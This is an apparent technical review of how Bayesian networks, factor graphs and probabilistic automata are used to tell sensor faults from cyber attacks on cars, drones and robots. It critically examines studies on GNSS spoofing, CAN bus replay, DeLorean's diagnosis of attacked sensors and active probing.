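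Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete combination:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If none of the ten variables has more than three parents, the tables need at most 80 numbers.

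The simplest network for the car has a node for the cause, with one arrow to the alert and another to the disagreement. It has no arrow between the alert and the disagreement because it assumes they are independent given the cause. If the alert came from the same comparison that revealed the disagreement, the network would need that arrow.

A car can be faulty and under attack at once, so a more realistic network has separate yes/no nodes for the fault and the attack, each with arrows to both signs. The two signs then have these tables:

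| Fault | Attack | Probability of the alert | Probability of the disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The last row comes from noisy-OR, a common shortcut that assumes each cause can produce the sign on its own. The alert is absent only if the fault fails to trigger it (0.4) and the attack fails to trigger it (0.1), so the probability of an alert is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. The shortcut saves a lot of work in larger networks. The table for a sign with eight possible causes has 256 rows, which noisy-OR fills from nine numbers.

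With a fault prior of 0.01 and an attack prior of 0.001, this network gives a 47% probability of an attack and a 40% probability of a fault, almost the same as before.

### How evidence for a fault counts against an attack

If a self-test then confirms that the car has a fault, the probability of an attack drops from 47% to about 1.3%, even though the test did not look for attacks. The fault already explains the alert and partly explains the disagreement, so they are weaker evidence of an attack.

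Pearl calls this "explaining away". *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes his best-known example, in which a burglar alarm goes off and the owner then hears on the radio about a nearby earthquake. The news makes a burglary less probable, even though burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated.

The effect doesn't occur in every network. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the exact condition, which in this example is that an attack must multiply the probability of the sign by less when there is already a fault. The alert meets this condition, since an attack raises its probability 90-fold without a fault (0.01 to 0.9) but only 1.6-fold with one (0.6 to 0.96). The effect reverses when two causes produce a result only together. For example, fire needs both fuel and a spark, and smoke can also come from something else, so when there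 is smoke, finding fuel makes a spark more probable.

Confirming a fault does not rule out an attack. The probability of an attack is still 1.3%, which is 13 times what it was before any evidence. This calculation assumes that faults and attacks arise independently. If an attack could damage the sensor, the model would need an arrow from the attack to the fault, and confirming the fault would then lower the probability of an attack much less.

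### Missing evidence

A network can still be used to estimate the likely cause when some readings are missing. In a tunnel, for example, the car has no GNSS position to compare with the position estimated from its wheels. The calculation then includes both possible results of that comparison, agreement and disagreement, each weighted by its probability. Under any given cause these two probabilities add up to 1, so the missing comparison doesn't affect the result.

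| GNSS and wheels, after the alert | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- |
| They disagree | 47% |
| No comparison possible | 5% |
| They agree | 1.2% |

A missing comparison is therefore different from one that shows no anomaly. But the method assumes that the reading is missing for reasons unrelated to the cause being inferred. Jamming also leaves a car without a GNSS position, so a model meant to cover jamming should treat "no position" as evidence, with its own likelihood under each cause.

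### Causes that are not on the list

Bayes' rule ranks only the causes it is given, and their posterior probabilities add up to 100% even if the true cause is missing. Suppose buildings reflect satellite signals in 2% of driving, and these reflections cause the alert 30% of the time and the disagreement 50% of the time. Adding this cause to the original example, and lowering the prior for normal driving to match, cuts the probability of an attack from 47% to 16%.

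A model's list of possible causes needs as much care as its probabilities. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a starting point for the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. It sorts faults in cameras, LiDARs and radars into five categories by root cause, including hardware and environmental faults. But a phenomenon such as heat can fall into two categories, because it can deform a sensor or slowly shift its calibration.

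### Where the numbers come from

Recorded data can supply some of the probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a detector raises an alert in normal driving, and test parts to estimate how often they fail. Software can also learn the structure of a diagnostic network from data. Olivain, Tiefenbacher and Kohl (2021) did this at BMW in *Bayesian Structural Learning for an Improved Diagnosis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, though for faults, not attacks. Bezemskij and colleagues trained a network on data from their robot under attack.

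Probabilities are harder to estimate for attacks than for faults. *Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) takes fault probabilities from failure-rate tests but has to take attack probabilities from rules in an attack model. Andersson and Dán have the same problem with likelihoods. They treat their detector's false alarm rates as known, because normal data is enough to measure them, but treat the share of attacks it misses as unknown and describe it with a range of plausible values. They set this share to 30% in their tests, which used only a simulated pole balancing on a cart.

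Scoring schemes can also inform the prior. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard, analysts can rate an attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes. The rating helps estimate an attack's chance of success if somebody tries it, but not how often anybody does, so it can't serve as a prior by itself.

Experts fill the remaining gaps, usually by estimating table entries directly.

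The GNSS test in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) combines these sources. It uses the signal's received power and distortion to choose between four causes, with priors of 0.6 for a clean signal, 0.2 for reflections, 0.15 for jamming and 0.05 for spoofing. The first three priors started from a hand-classified recording of a GPS receiver moving through a city. The recording contained no spoofing, so the spoofing prior is an assumption meant to represent a heightened threat.

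The test also assigns a penalty to each mistake. The penalty is 1 for missing a spoofing attack, 0.4 for a false alarm, and only 0.2 for mistaking spoofing for jamming, because the receiver withholds its position in both cases. The test picks the cause with the lowest expected penalty, which is not always the most probable one.

### Are attack priors just guesses?

The main objection to these models is that nobody knows the prior probability of an attack. Known attacks on cars outside research are too rare to give a reliable rate. The rate is also less stable than a part's failure rate, because attackers choose when and where to act. In the worked example, raising the attack prior from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises the estimated probability of an attack from 8% to 90%, so a reported "47%" is far less precise than it looks.

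The usual reply is that any alarm threshold implicitly relies on the same guess. Suppose a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The car should then raise an alarm only if the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the example, the first alert raises it to only 5%, so the car should wait for more evidence. An engineer who accepts that ratio but makes the car respond to every alert is acting as if the attack prior were at least 0.18%, nearly twice the 0.1% in the example.

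The same reasoning gives a formula for the best threshold on a score between 0 and 1 that does not already include the prior:

threshold = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + M × p]

The prior probability of an attack is p, the loss from a false alarm is F, and the loss from a missed attack is M. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) applies this formula to attacks on computer networks, with M set to ten times F. The threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.26 as the assumed share of attacks rises from 5% to 22%. *An Information Theoretic Location Verification System for Wireless Networks* (2012) uses a different measure of performance, but its best threshold also depends on how common intrusions are.

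An engineer can avoid stating a prior by fixing the false positive rate instead, as in the chi-square test. But choosing 1% over 0.1% still involves a judgment about how much an alarm is worth, which depends partly on how often attacks happen. Some guess about the attack rate therefore seems unavoidable, though that doesn't make the guess any better. The prior also can't be worked out from the threshold alone, because the threshold depends on how harmful the engineer considers false alarms and missed attacks.

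An explicit prior is useful because people can debate it and change it. The 2017 GNSS paper suggests raising the spoofing prior when a receiver enters an area where spoofers have been active.

Some misdiagnoses blamed on priors may come more from weak evidence. That GNSS test mistook spoofing for jamming about 4% of the time in simulation but 82% of the time on real recordings. *Maximum-Likelihood Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication* (Gross, Kilic and Humphreys, 2017) kept the priors but used a more sensitive distortion measurement, which cut the error rate on real recordings to 17%. The larger problem was that the original measurement separated the two causes in simulation but not in practice.

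### How much small changes matter

Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe the standard check, sensitivity analysis, in which the designer varies a network's probabilities over a plausible range and watches how the output changes. *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults* (Ahsan, Zhu and Liu, 2026) applies such a check to a network for electricity systems with small, scattered generators such as solar panels. The problem is similar in vehicles, where a fault and an attack can also set off identical alerts.

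The model combines evidence from network traffic, program logs and electrical measurements. Experts supplied its probability tables. It has a separate node for each of three causes, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. In all four test cases, it gave the true cause the highest probability. Ahsan and colleagues then changed a few table entries in two of the cases, mostly from 0.9 to between 0.7 and 0.8. In a separate test, they gave one piece of evidence in the first case and two in the second a 50% probability of being present.

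| Test | System fault | False data attack | Memory attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cause a fault, original | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| Tables changed | 51% | 51% | 35% |
| One piece of evidence uncertain | 52% | 55% | 31% |
| True cause a false data attack, original | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Tables changed | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Two pieces of evidence uncertain | 52% | 61% | 28% |

In the first case the fault was no longer the single most probable cause, and with uncertain evidence the network ranked an attack above it. In the second case the true cause remained the most probable throughout. Ahsan and colleagues call the changes slight, but lowering an entry from 0.9 to 0.7 triples the probability of the opposite outcome, from 10% to 30%. Still, two experts could plausibly differ by that much, so the result is a reason to be cautious about tables based on judgement alone.

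The network's design may add to the problem, because its arrows run from the evidence to the causes, the reverse of the car example. The experts' tables already include a judgement of how common attacks are, so the network has no separate prior for an attack that could be adjusted on its own. When two causes share a sign, evidence for one also doesn't lower the probability of the other, which may be why the network gave a false data attack a probability of 55% when the true cause was a fault.

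## Can a model tell what kind of attack is under way?

Software can learn the tables of a Bayesian network from data, so experts don't have to supply them. Bezemskij and colleagues had software learn both the arrows and the tables from recordings of their robot in normal operation and under attack. The resulting network, which they presented at a conference in Exeter in June 2017, gives the probabilities of normal behaviour, a cyber attack and a physical attack.

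The kind of attack affects how a vehicle should respond. If a magnet has disturbed the compass, the other readings are probably still accurate, and the compass may recover once the vehicle moves away. If someone is sending false packets over the CAN bus, every reading that travels over the bus is suspect.

### Seventeen readings, each normal or anomalous

The robot had to reach a destination while random events diverted it from its route. Bezemskij and colleagues monitored 17 features as it travelled.

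| Domain | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber (4) | Packet arrival time, packet sequence number, packet rate on the CAN bus, an indicator of the robot's current action |
| Physical (13) | Battery voltage, compass bearing, pitch, roll, temperature, distance to obstacles on each of four sides, four motors |

Some features updated 30 times a second and others once every two seconds. The robot's radio link could transmit only once a second, so the researchers combined the data into one record per second.

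They staged two cyber attacks and one physical attack. The cyber attacks replayed packets, one on the wireless link between the robot and its operator and the other on the CAN bus. The physical attack magnetically disturbed the compass.

The network receives a label for each feature, normal or anomalous, rather than the readings themselves. A first stage assigns the label by comparing the feature with a signature of 11 characteristics learned from attack-free runs. These include the feature's lowest and highest values, its standard deviation, and how often it strays from its usual level by a given amount. For example, if 5% to 12% of a distance sensor's readings normally stray by between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations, and 30% now do, that characteristic is anomalous.

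The first stage treats a compass bearing and a battery voltage the same way, so engineers can move it to another vehicle without redesigning it. It also needs no examples of attacks. It is hard to decide how many anomalies should count. Seventeen features with 11 characteristics each give 187 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 85% of normal records would set off at least one.

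*Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions* (Bezemskij, 2017), a doctoral thesis, measured this effect. When any anomaly counted as abnormal behaviour, the first stage did no better than guessing. Its AUC peaked at 0.930 when the threshold was three or four anomalous features, and fell at five or six. A separate test, which judged each run as a whole, gave an AUC of 0.905 on 14 normal runs and 30 attack runs. Giving less weight to characteristics that often look anomalous in normal runs improved that result. On a second robotic vehicle, the AUC was about 0.85.

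All these figures measure how well the first stage tells normal behaviour from abnormal. That stage can't identify the kind of attack, so the researchers added the network.

### Learning the network from recordings

With 17 features, there are too many possible networks to try them all, so Bezemskij and colleagues used hill climbing. This method builds a network by adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time. At each step it makes the change that most improves a score, and it stops when no single change helps. The score typically combines a measure of how well the network fits the data with a penalty for having many arrows. The researchers preferred hill climbing to several other algorithms they tried because it produced a graph without cycles that connected all the features.

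The arrows that hill climbing finds show which variables tend to change together, so they need not run from cause to effect. The software then fills in the tables by counting. A simplified, hypothetical version with two features shows how the result works:

| Cause | Share of the recordings | Compass anomalous | CAN packet rate anomalous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Cyber attack | 10% | 10% | 90% |
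| Physical attack | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose the compass is anomalous and the packet rate is normal. If the two features are independent given the cause, Bayes' rule gives a 65% probability of a physical attack, 34% of normal behaviour and 1% of a cyber attack.

The 65% depends on the first column, which reflects how many attacks the researchers chose to stage. If each kind of attack took up only 0.1% of real driving, the same evidence would give a 1.5% probability of a physical attack. A network trained this way therefore needs a more realistic prior before anyone acts on its probabilities. The problem doesn't show up in its AUC, because changing the prior hardly affects how the records rank.

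### Which features helped

Bezemskij and colleagues trained the network on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%. They plotted ROC curves for the network using all 17 features, only the cyber features, and only the physical features, and compared the curves in words.

| Features used | Cyber attacks | Normal behaviour | Physical attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 | Very high accuracy | A little lower | A little lower |
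| 4 cyber | Same as with all 17 | Worse than with all 17 | Worse than with all 17 |
| 13 physical | Worse than with all 17 | Worse than with all 17 | Slightly better than with all 17 |

It makes sense that four features are enough to recognize the cyber attacks, since replayed packets directly change the packet rate and the sequence numbers. The physical features also revealed cyber attacks reasonably well, probably because, according to the thesis, heavy replay on the CAN bus made the robot's internal systems pick up false sensor readings.

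Physical attacks were harder to recognize because the mission's random diversions made the robot's readings vary a lot even in normal runs, which partly hid the effect of the magnet.

Oddly, the network recognized physical attacks slightly better without the cyber features. Bezemskij and colleagues suggest that features from the other domain can act as noisy evidence. Suppose the CAN packet rate is anomalous in 5% of records, with or without a magnet near the compass. If it happened to be anomalous in 10% of the training records with the magnet, an anomalous packet rate would double the network's estimated odds of a physical attack. Harmless glitches on the bus would then make some normal records rank above real attacks.

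The difference may also be due to chance. The researchers call it relatively small and report results for only one split of the data. They also don't say whether they kept each run entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Records taken a second apart in the same run are often nearly identical, so dividing runs between the two sets would make all the results look better than they should.

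### What the three categories leave out

The first stage can flag an attack it has never encountered, but the network can only place that attack in one of the three categories. The network needs labelled examples of each category, and the only physical attack in its training data was the disturbed compass. Its "physical attack" category is therefore close to a "disturbed compass" category, and there is no evidence that it would recognize interference with other sensors, such as the distance sensors.

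The network also has no category for a fault. One of the robot's wheels broke during the experiments, and Bezemskij reports that the first stage flagged the broken wheel as abnormal. The network would have had to classify it as normal, a cyber attack or a physical attack. Physical attack seems the most likely label, since a broken wheel affects the motors and the robot's movement. The 2026 network for electricity systems avoids this problem with a separate node for faults.

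The method works well only at about one sample a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 17 metres between samples. The CAN bus carries one message at a time, so faster sampling would combine a new compass bearing with motor readings from a moment earlier, and the mismatch could look like an anomaly. The thesis recommends collecting several samples from several sources before querying the network, which reduces false alarms but delays the answer further.

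The readings treated as normal also have to match what the vehicle is doing. Bezemskij limited the work to routine missions. He gives the example of a drone, whose readings are much rougher during take-off than when cruising, and proposes that the vehicle identify its current state and switch to the matching thresholds. A car that drives on motorways and in car parks would probably need to do the same.

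Computing power is less of an obstacle for the first stage, which took 1.7 millionths of a second per reading on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The researchers built the network itself in R, a statistics package. According to the thesis, a query takes more computation when some readings are missing, because the software must also calculate probabilities for those.

### A faster check on the CAN bus

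Pascale, Adinolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity in Automotive*, used a Bayesian network on a much shorter timescale. Their detector records the state of a car every 4 milliseconds and processes the records in groups of ten. For each signal, it discards the highest and lowest of the ten values and averages the rest. If nine speed readings are 50 km/h and a glitch makes the tenth 200 km/h, this method gives 50 km/h instead of the plain average of 65 km/h.

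The detector then works in two steps. The first applies simple checks on how the values change over time and how they relate to one another. If nothing looks suspicious, it stops there. Otherwise the averages go to a Bayesian network with 15 nodes in three layers:

1. Nine nodes hold data from the car, such as steering, throttle, brake and engine speed.
2. Five nodes hold information derived from that data, such as acceleration and whether there is an obstacle within 20 metres.
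3. One node gives the probability of an attack.

The network groups values into ranges, such as "medium" for any speed from 50 to 90 km/h. The researchers based the arrows on a map of how a car's parts relate, drawn up with experts, and used data only to fill in the tables. This makes the network easier to interpret than one that software has learned from scratch, since an engineer can check whether each arrow makes sense.

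Using two steps reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If each step wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases, independently of the other, both would wrongly flag 0.25%. But if each caught 95% of attacks, the two together would catch about 90%. In practice the steps are not independent, because they use the same values.

The network outputs only "attack" or "no attack", so it doesn't identify the type. Pascale and colleagues tested it on several types separately, using traffic from a driving simulator and public recordings from a Kia Soul. They report very high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) for flooding, messages with random content and messages that impersonate another unit.

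Results were worse in a fourth condition, "Attack Free State", which the paper lists as an attack but defines as normal CAN messages. Pascale and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this attack being easy to mistake for a malfunction. If the recordings contain only normal traffic, the lower scores suggest false alarms.

The rest of the evidence is also weak. The simulation ran for about a day, but its recordings contain only about 8,158 frames, or 33 seconds of traffic at one frame every 4 milliseconds. The paper also doesn't explain how a network with nodes for lane crossings and LiDAR obstacles could use the raw traffic of a Kia, whose message formats the manufacturer keeps secret.

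### Spoofing or jamming, as seen from the roadside

*Integrated Sensing and Communication for Joint GPS Spoofing and Jamming Detection* (Krayani, Barabino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two attacks that can both give a roadside unit the wrong position for a vehicle. In the paper's simulation, each vehicle works out its position by GPS and sends it to the unit by radio. A GPS spoofer makes the vehicle report a false position over a working radio link. A jammer interferes with the link itself, and here it alters the message rather than blocking it, so the unit decodes the wrong position.

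The roadside unit can tell these attacks apart by checking the radio signal as well as the position. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same nodes at each moment and links each moment to the next. The network's three levels represent a general pattern of movement, the exact state, and the noisy measurement.

To learn the patterns, the unit first predicts each signal as if only random noise affected it, then groups the prediction errors into clusters. A cluster might correspond to a steady left turn. The unit does this separately for the radio signals and the vehicles' trajectories, then learns how often each radio pattern occurs with each trajectory pattern. It can then predict the next radio signal and, from that, where the vehicle should be.

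Each prediction is a probability distribution, and the unit scores how little it overlaps with the distribution implied by the measurement. The score is zero for a perfect match. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a gap of 2 metres between their centres gives a score of 0.125, and a gap of 20 metres gives 12.5. The threshold is the average score in normal training data plus three standard deviations. Two scores and two thresholds lead to the diagnosis:

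| Radio score | Trajectory score | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | No attack |
| High | High | Jamming of the radio link |
| Normal | High | GPS spoofing |
| High | Normal | None given |

In simulation, the method detected jamming with a probability near 1 at every strength tested. It also detected spoofing with high probability and raised no false spoofing alarms. A model with five clusters for each signal predicted better than one with 25, because more clusters weaken the link between any two patterns.

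The final step is a fixed rule, so it gives no probabilities and uses no priors. It diagnoses "GPS spoofing" whenever something shifts the reported position but leaves the radio signal intact. It would probably give the same diagnosis for a faulty GPS receiver, satellite signals that bounce off buildings, or a vehicle that deliberately reports a false position. If a jammer and a spoofer were active together, the unit would report only the jammer.

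Krayani and colleagues simulated two vehicles moving at 40 km/h along recorded paths through one junction, and assumed that the unit knew the state of the radio channel. They plan to test more vehicles and more varied radio conditions. An unusual manoeuvre that is missing from the training data, such as a U-turn, could also raise the trajectory score.

### Can an attack always be told from normal driving?

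All of these models assume that an attack leaves some trace in the data. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes, 2025) examines when that is true. It uses a probabilistic automaton, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, to model an autonomous car following a human-driven car.

The states are the possible distances between the cars, which are zero, one, two or three units. Zero is a collision, and at three the front car is out of range. From a distance of one or two, the gap stays the same with probability 0.8 and closes or opens by one unit with probability 0.1 each. A controller in the rear car prevents the gap from closing when it is one unit. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, so the chance that the gap opens rises to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

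Suppose the gap is one unit and a false reading makes it look like two. The controller then allows the car to move forward, and it may hit the car in front. A detector that checks only whether each reading is possible raises no alarm, because the gap sometimes does open from one to two. But it does so only 11% of the time, while under this attack the reading always appears. The detection level compares the two:

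detection level = P(attack) / [P(attack) + P(normal)]

Here P(attack) is the probability of the whole sequence of events under attack, and P(normal) is the probability that normal driving produces the same readings. Suppose the gap stays at two, closes to one, and then appears to open again. The probability is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 under attack and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.0089 under normal driving, so the detection level is 0.9.

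One such sequence doesn't prove much, since a different attack might be harder to detect. Fahim and colleagues therefore call a system detectable at a given confidence level, above 0.5, only if every attack that could cause a collision meets that level at the last point when the controller can still prevent the collision. Their earlier method checked one attack at a time. The new one combines the normal system and all possible false readings in a single graph and searches it for the sequence with the weakest evidence. This is a shortest-path problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The two-car system is detectable at a level of 0.9.

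A level of 0.9 means that the readings are nine times as probable under attack as in normal driving. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on the prior probability of an attack. If that prior is 0.1%, the probability of an attack after these readings is about 0.9%, not 90%.

The result also depends on how unusual the false reading is. If the gap opened half the time in normal driving, the same attack would be only twice as probable as normal behaviour, and the detection level would fall to 0.67. If an attack and normal driving produce the same readings equally often, no model can tell them apart.

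The analysis is purely mathematical. It assumes the probability of every event is known and reduces the road to four distances, so the 0.9 applies only to the example, not to any real car. It is mainly useful at the design stage, where it could show that a vehicle needs another sensor because its existing ones can't reveal an attack in time.

### From the kind of attack to the sensor

Bezemskij and Loukas continued to work on the problem with other researchers. *A taxonomy and survey of cyber-physical intrusion detection approaches for vehicles* (Loukas, Karapistoli and colleagues, 2018) classifies detection methods across different types of vehicle. Later work has also used Bayesian networks to study which sensors an attack has reached, which is a different question from what kind of attack it is.

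In the 2026 paper by Andersson and Dán, the network has a yes/no node for whether each sensor is under attack. These nodes lead to the quantities that the system estimates from the sensors, and those lead to the detector's alerts. The simulated cart has three sensors (a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit), so the network covers eight combinations, from no sensor under attack to all three. The network does not distinguish cyber attacks from physical ones, but it identifies which readings the controller should stop using.

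Andersson and Dán assume that attacks on different sensors are independent, reasoning that a powerful attacker could target any of them. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it gives simultaneous attacks on several sensors a very low probability. If each of three sensors has a 1% prior probability of being under attack, the prior probability that all three are is one in a million. On a car, someone who can write to the CAN bus may be able to falsify several sensors' readings, so the true probability could be much higher.

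## How can a model work out which sensor is under attack?

A vehicle has to identify which sensor is under attack before it can ignore that sensor, and sensor fusion makes this harder. Suppose a car fuses two position readings with equal weight. GNSS gives 108 metres along the road, and LiDAR matched against a map gives 100. The fused estimate is 104, so both readings have a residual (their distance from the estimate) of 4 metres, and the car can't tell from the residuals which sensor is wrong. The error also spreads to any speed that software calculates from successive fused positions.

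*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that most fusion methods that tolerate a degraded sensor reduce its influence without identifying which sensor is degraded.

When two sensors disagree, further evidence can help show which one is wrong. If the car's motion model predicts 101 metres, the GNSS residual is 7 metres and the LiDAR residual only 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends keeping a separate chi-square score for each sensor, with a moving average to catch slow decline. The filter can then raise the variance it assumes for the suspect sensor. In the earlier Kalman filter example, raising the receiver's variance from 3 to 99 cuts the gain K from 0.25 to 0.01, so a residual of 40 metres moves the estimate by 0.4 metres instead of 10.

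This works well for a sudden error. But if the filter has followed a slow drift, the accurate sensors may be the ones that seem to disagree with its estimate.

### DeLorean: tracing errors back to sensors

DeLorean, the system that Dash and colleagues built for drones and small rovers, looks at many estimated quantities at once. It covers five types of sensor: GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer. A separate detector raises the first alert, and DeLorean then takes four steps:

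1. For each of 18 quantities, such as position, speed and tilt along each axis, it calculates two recent changes. One is the difference between the latest two values, and the other is the difference between the two values before those.
2. It compares both changes with a threshold for that quantity.
3. A function returns 1 if both changes exceed the threshold and 0 otherwise.
4. A table links each quantity to a sensor. Position and speed point to GPS, for example, and tilt and rate of turn point to the gyroscope. If the function returns 1 for a quantity, DeLorean treats the linked sensor as under attack.

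The threshold δ comes from the changes e recorded on 15 to 25 attack-free missions per vehicle:

δ = median(e) + k × standard deviation(e)

Dash and colleagues found that k = 3 kept normal changes below the threshold and checked this on another 15 missions. If the median change in a quantity were 0.6 metres and the standard deviation 0.4, the threshold would be 1.8 metres. Changes of 2.5 and 2.2 metres would count as evidence of an attack on the sensor, but changes of 2.5 and 0.3 metres, perhaps from a gust of wind, would not.

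The table in step 4 suits a small vehicle on which each quantity depends mainly on one sensor. On a car that works out its position from GNSS, LiDAR and cameras together, the same error could come from any of several sensors.

### What the factor graph adds

Dash and colleagues describe this procedure as a factor graph, which writes a joint probability as a product of small functions. For three variables it might be:

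P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₁, x₂) × f₃(x₂, x₃) / Z

Z is the sum of the product over every combination of values, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A factor graph, like a Bayesian network, needs far fewer numbers than a list of every combination's probability. The functions in a factor graph don't have to be probabilities, as the entries in a Bayesian network's tables do, so engineers can write them by hand.

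In DeLorean, the functions return only 0 or 1, so a sensor's probability of being under attack can only be 0 or 1. The starting assumption that each sensor is equally likely to be attacked or not therefore has no effect. The functions also return 0 for "not under attack" regardless of the errors. When the errors are small, both outcomes score 0 and the formula gives no probability, but the system treats the sensor as sound.

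So DeLorean behaves much like a threshold rule that requires two large changes instead of one. Its false positive rate is low, which Dash and colleagues attribute to its use of four successive readings, but a threshold rule could use them too.

### The objection to measured probabilities

Dash and colleagues considered estimating the likelihoods from experiments and applying Bayes' rule, but rejected the idea because nobody knows how many experiments would be enough. They also objected that an error that never occurred in the experiments would get a probability of zero, so the model could wrongly rule out an attack on a sensor.

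The second problem has a standard remedy. Suppose engineers sort errors into four size ranges and record 20 cases under attack and 100 without. If one range contains two normal cases and no attacks, an error in that range sets the probability of an attack to exactly zero. No later evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

Smoothing adds a small count, often one, to every range. The likelihoods become 1/24 under attack and 3/104 in normal operation. Starting from equal priors, the probability of an attack is 59%, so the reading is only weak evidence of an attack. For errors larger than any in the experiments, engineers can fit a continuous distribution, such as a normal curve, which gives every error size some probability.

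The first objection is harder to answer, since a few staged attacks may not represent what a real attacker would do. But DeLorean has a similar problem, because its thresholds come from a limited set of normal missions, and a manoeuvre missing from that set could exceed them without any attack.

### How well the diagnosis worked

Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean on six vehicles: three real drones, a real rover, and a simulated drone and rover. They report that it identified the attacked sensors 96% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%, and recovered the vehicle in 93% of cases, meaning the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

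In simulation, DeLorean's diagnosis was right in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56% to 62.5% for three alternatives that applied a threshold to each residual. On the four real vehicles, DeLorean's average ranged from 92% to 98%, with false positive rates of 2% to 6%.

The simulated false positive rate of 5% comes from one of only 20 missions in wind. The alternatives had false positives in three or four of their 20 missions, a difference that chance could easily produce. These rates are also per mission, so they are a poor guide to how often a false diagnosis would occur in an hour of driving.

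Once DeLorean has identified the attacked sensors, it stops using them and predicts the missing quantities with a motion model, while continuing to use the other sensors. The prediction starts from states that the vehicle saved before the alert, during a time window with no alarms.

Some earlier recovery methods stop using all sensors as soon as there is an alert. In one flight test, false GPS and accelerometer readings affected a drone during take-off and landing. With a method that dropped all five sensors, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from its destination. On a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone strayed by at most 1.5 metres during the first attack and landed at its destination.

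The simulated missions show the same advantage, until there is no good sensor left:

| Sensor types attacked | Correct diagnosis | Missions completed, distrusting only diagnosed sensors | Missions completed, distrusting all sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | Not broken down | 82% | 82% |

Software on the vehicles added the false values, as in the SAVIOR tests, and the missions had no obstacles. The 10-metre allowance is reasonable for a small drone, but on a road it is about three lanes wide. Recovery also depends on detecting the attack quickly. The detector took 15 to 18 seconds to catch the slowest GPS attacks, and a car at 60 km/h covers 250 to 300 metres in that time.

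### A separate belief for each sensor

Andersson and Dán treat the diagnosis as a matter of degree. In their network, the simulated cart's wheel encoder and camera feed the position estimate, while the encoder and the inertial unit feed the velocity estimate. The model counts an estimate as compromised if any sensor feeding it is under attack.

The network uses alerts about the estimates to infer which sensor is under attack. A simplified example uses only the position and velocity estimates and assumes a 1% prior probability of attack on each sensor, a 5% false positive rate and a 30% miss rate.

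| Alerts | Encoder under attack | Camera under attack | Inertial unit under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and velocity | 61% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Position only | 3.8% | 12% | 0.3% |

When the position and velocity estimates both trigger alerts, a single attack on the encoder is a more likely explanation than separate attacks on the camera and the inertial unit. When only the position estimate does, the camera is the most likely target, because an attack on the encoder would probably have disturbed velocity too. A 12% probability of attack is still not enough to stop using the camera, but repeated alerts can provide enough evidence to decide whether it is under attack.

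The method also avoids the zero-probability problem, because allowing for a range of possible miss rates acts as smoothing. The paper's formula for this step appears to swap the attacked and normal cases compared with its own definitions, presumably by mistake.

### Probing when the belief is uncertain

Waiting for more alerts doesn't always reveal which sensor is under attack. If the inertial unit is still under attack after an attack on the encoder has ended, velocity alerts continue, and an attack on either sensor could explain them. The system then makes a small movement to distinguish between the two explanations.

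The software keeps a short history of readings so it can estimate the cart's position both with and without the suspect sensor. From the pushes that are safe under both estimates, it chooses the one whose predicted results differ most between them. After the push, it compares the next measurement with each prediction and updates the probability that the sensor is under attack.

Probing can reveal which sensor is under attack only if the effect of a push depends on the state of the system. A push affects a leaning pole differently from an upright one, so a model that assumes the pole is leaning predicts a different outcome from one that assumes it is upright.

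Probing also disturbs the vehicle, so the system probes only when the probability of an attack on a sensor is within a set range. Andersson and Dán used software to tune that range on simulated random attacks, and this gave a range of 50% to 59%. When they repeated the tuning on attack-free data, the range shrank until the system never probed. The best range therefore depends on how often the designer expects attacks, as alarm thresholds do.

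Each attack was simulated 50 times, and a run failed if the pole fell. The comparison methods either reduced the weight of suspicious readings or ignored all sensors during an alert and relied on prediction. Some of these coped with a half-second attack on the encoder, but they failed every time in the longer attacks because their predictions drifted. Both versions of the new method failed much less often. The version that probed did better than the one that didn't, especially when more than one sensor was attacked. Neither version failed when there was no attack.

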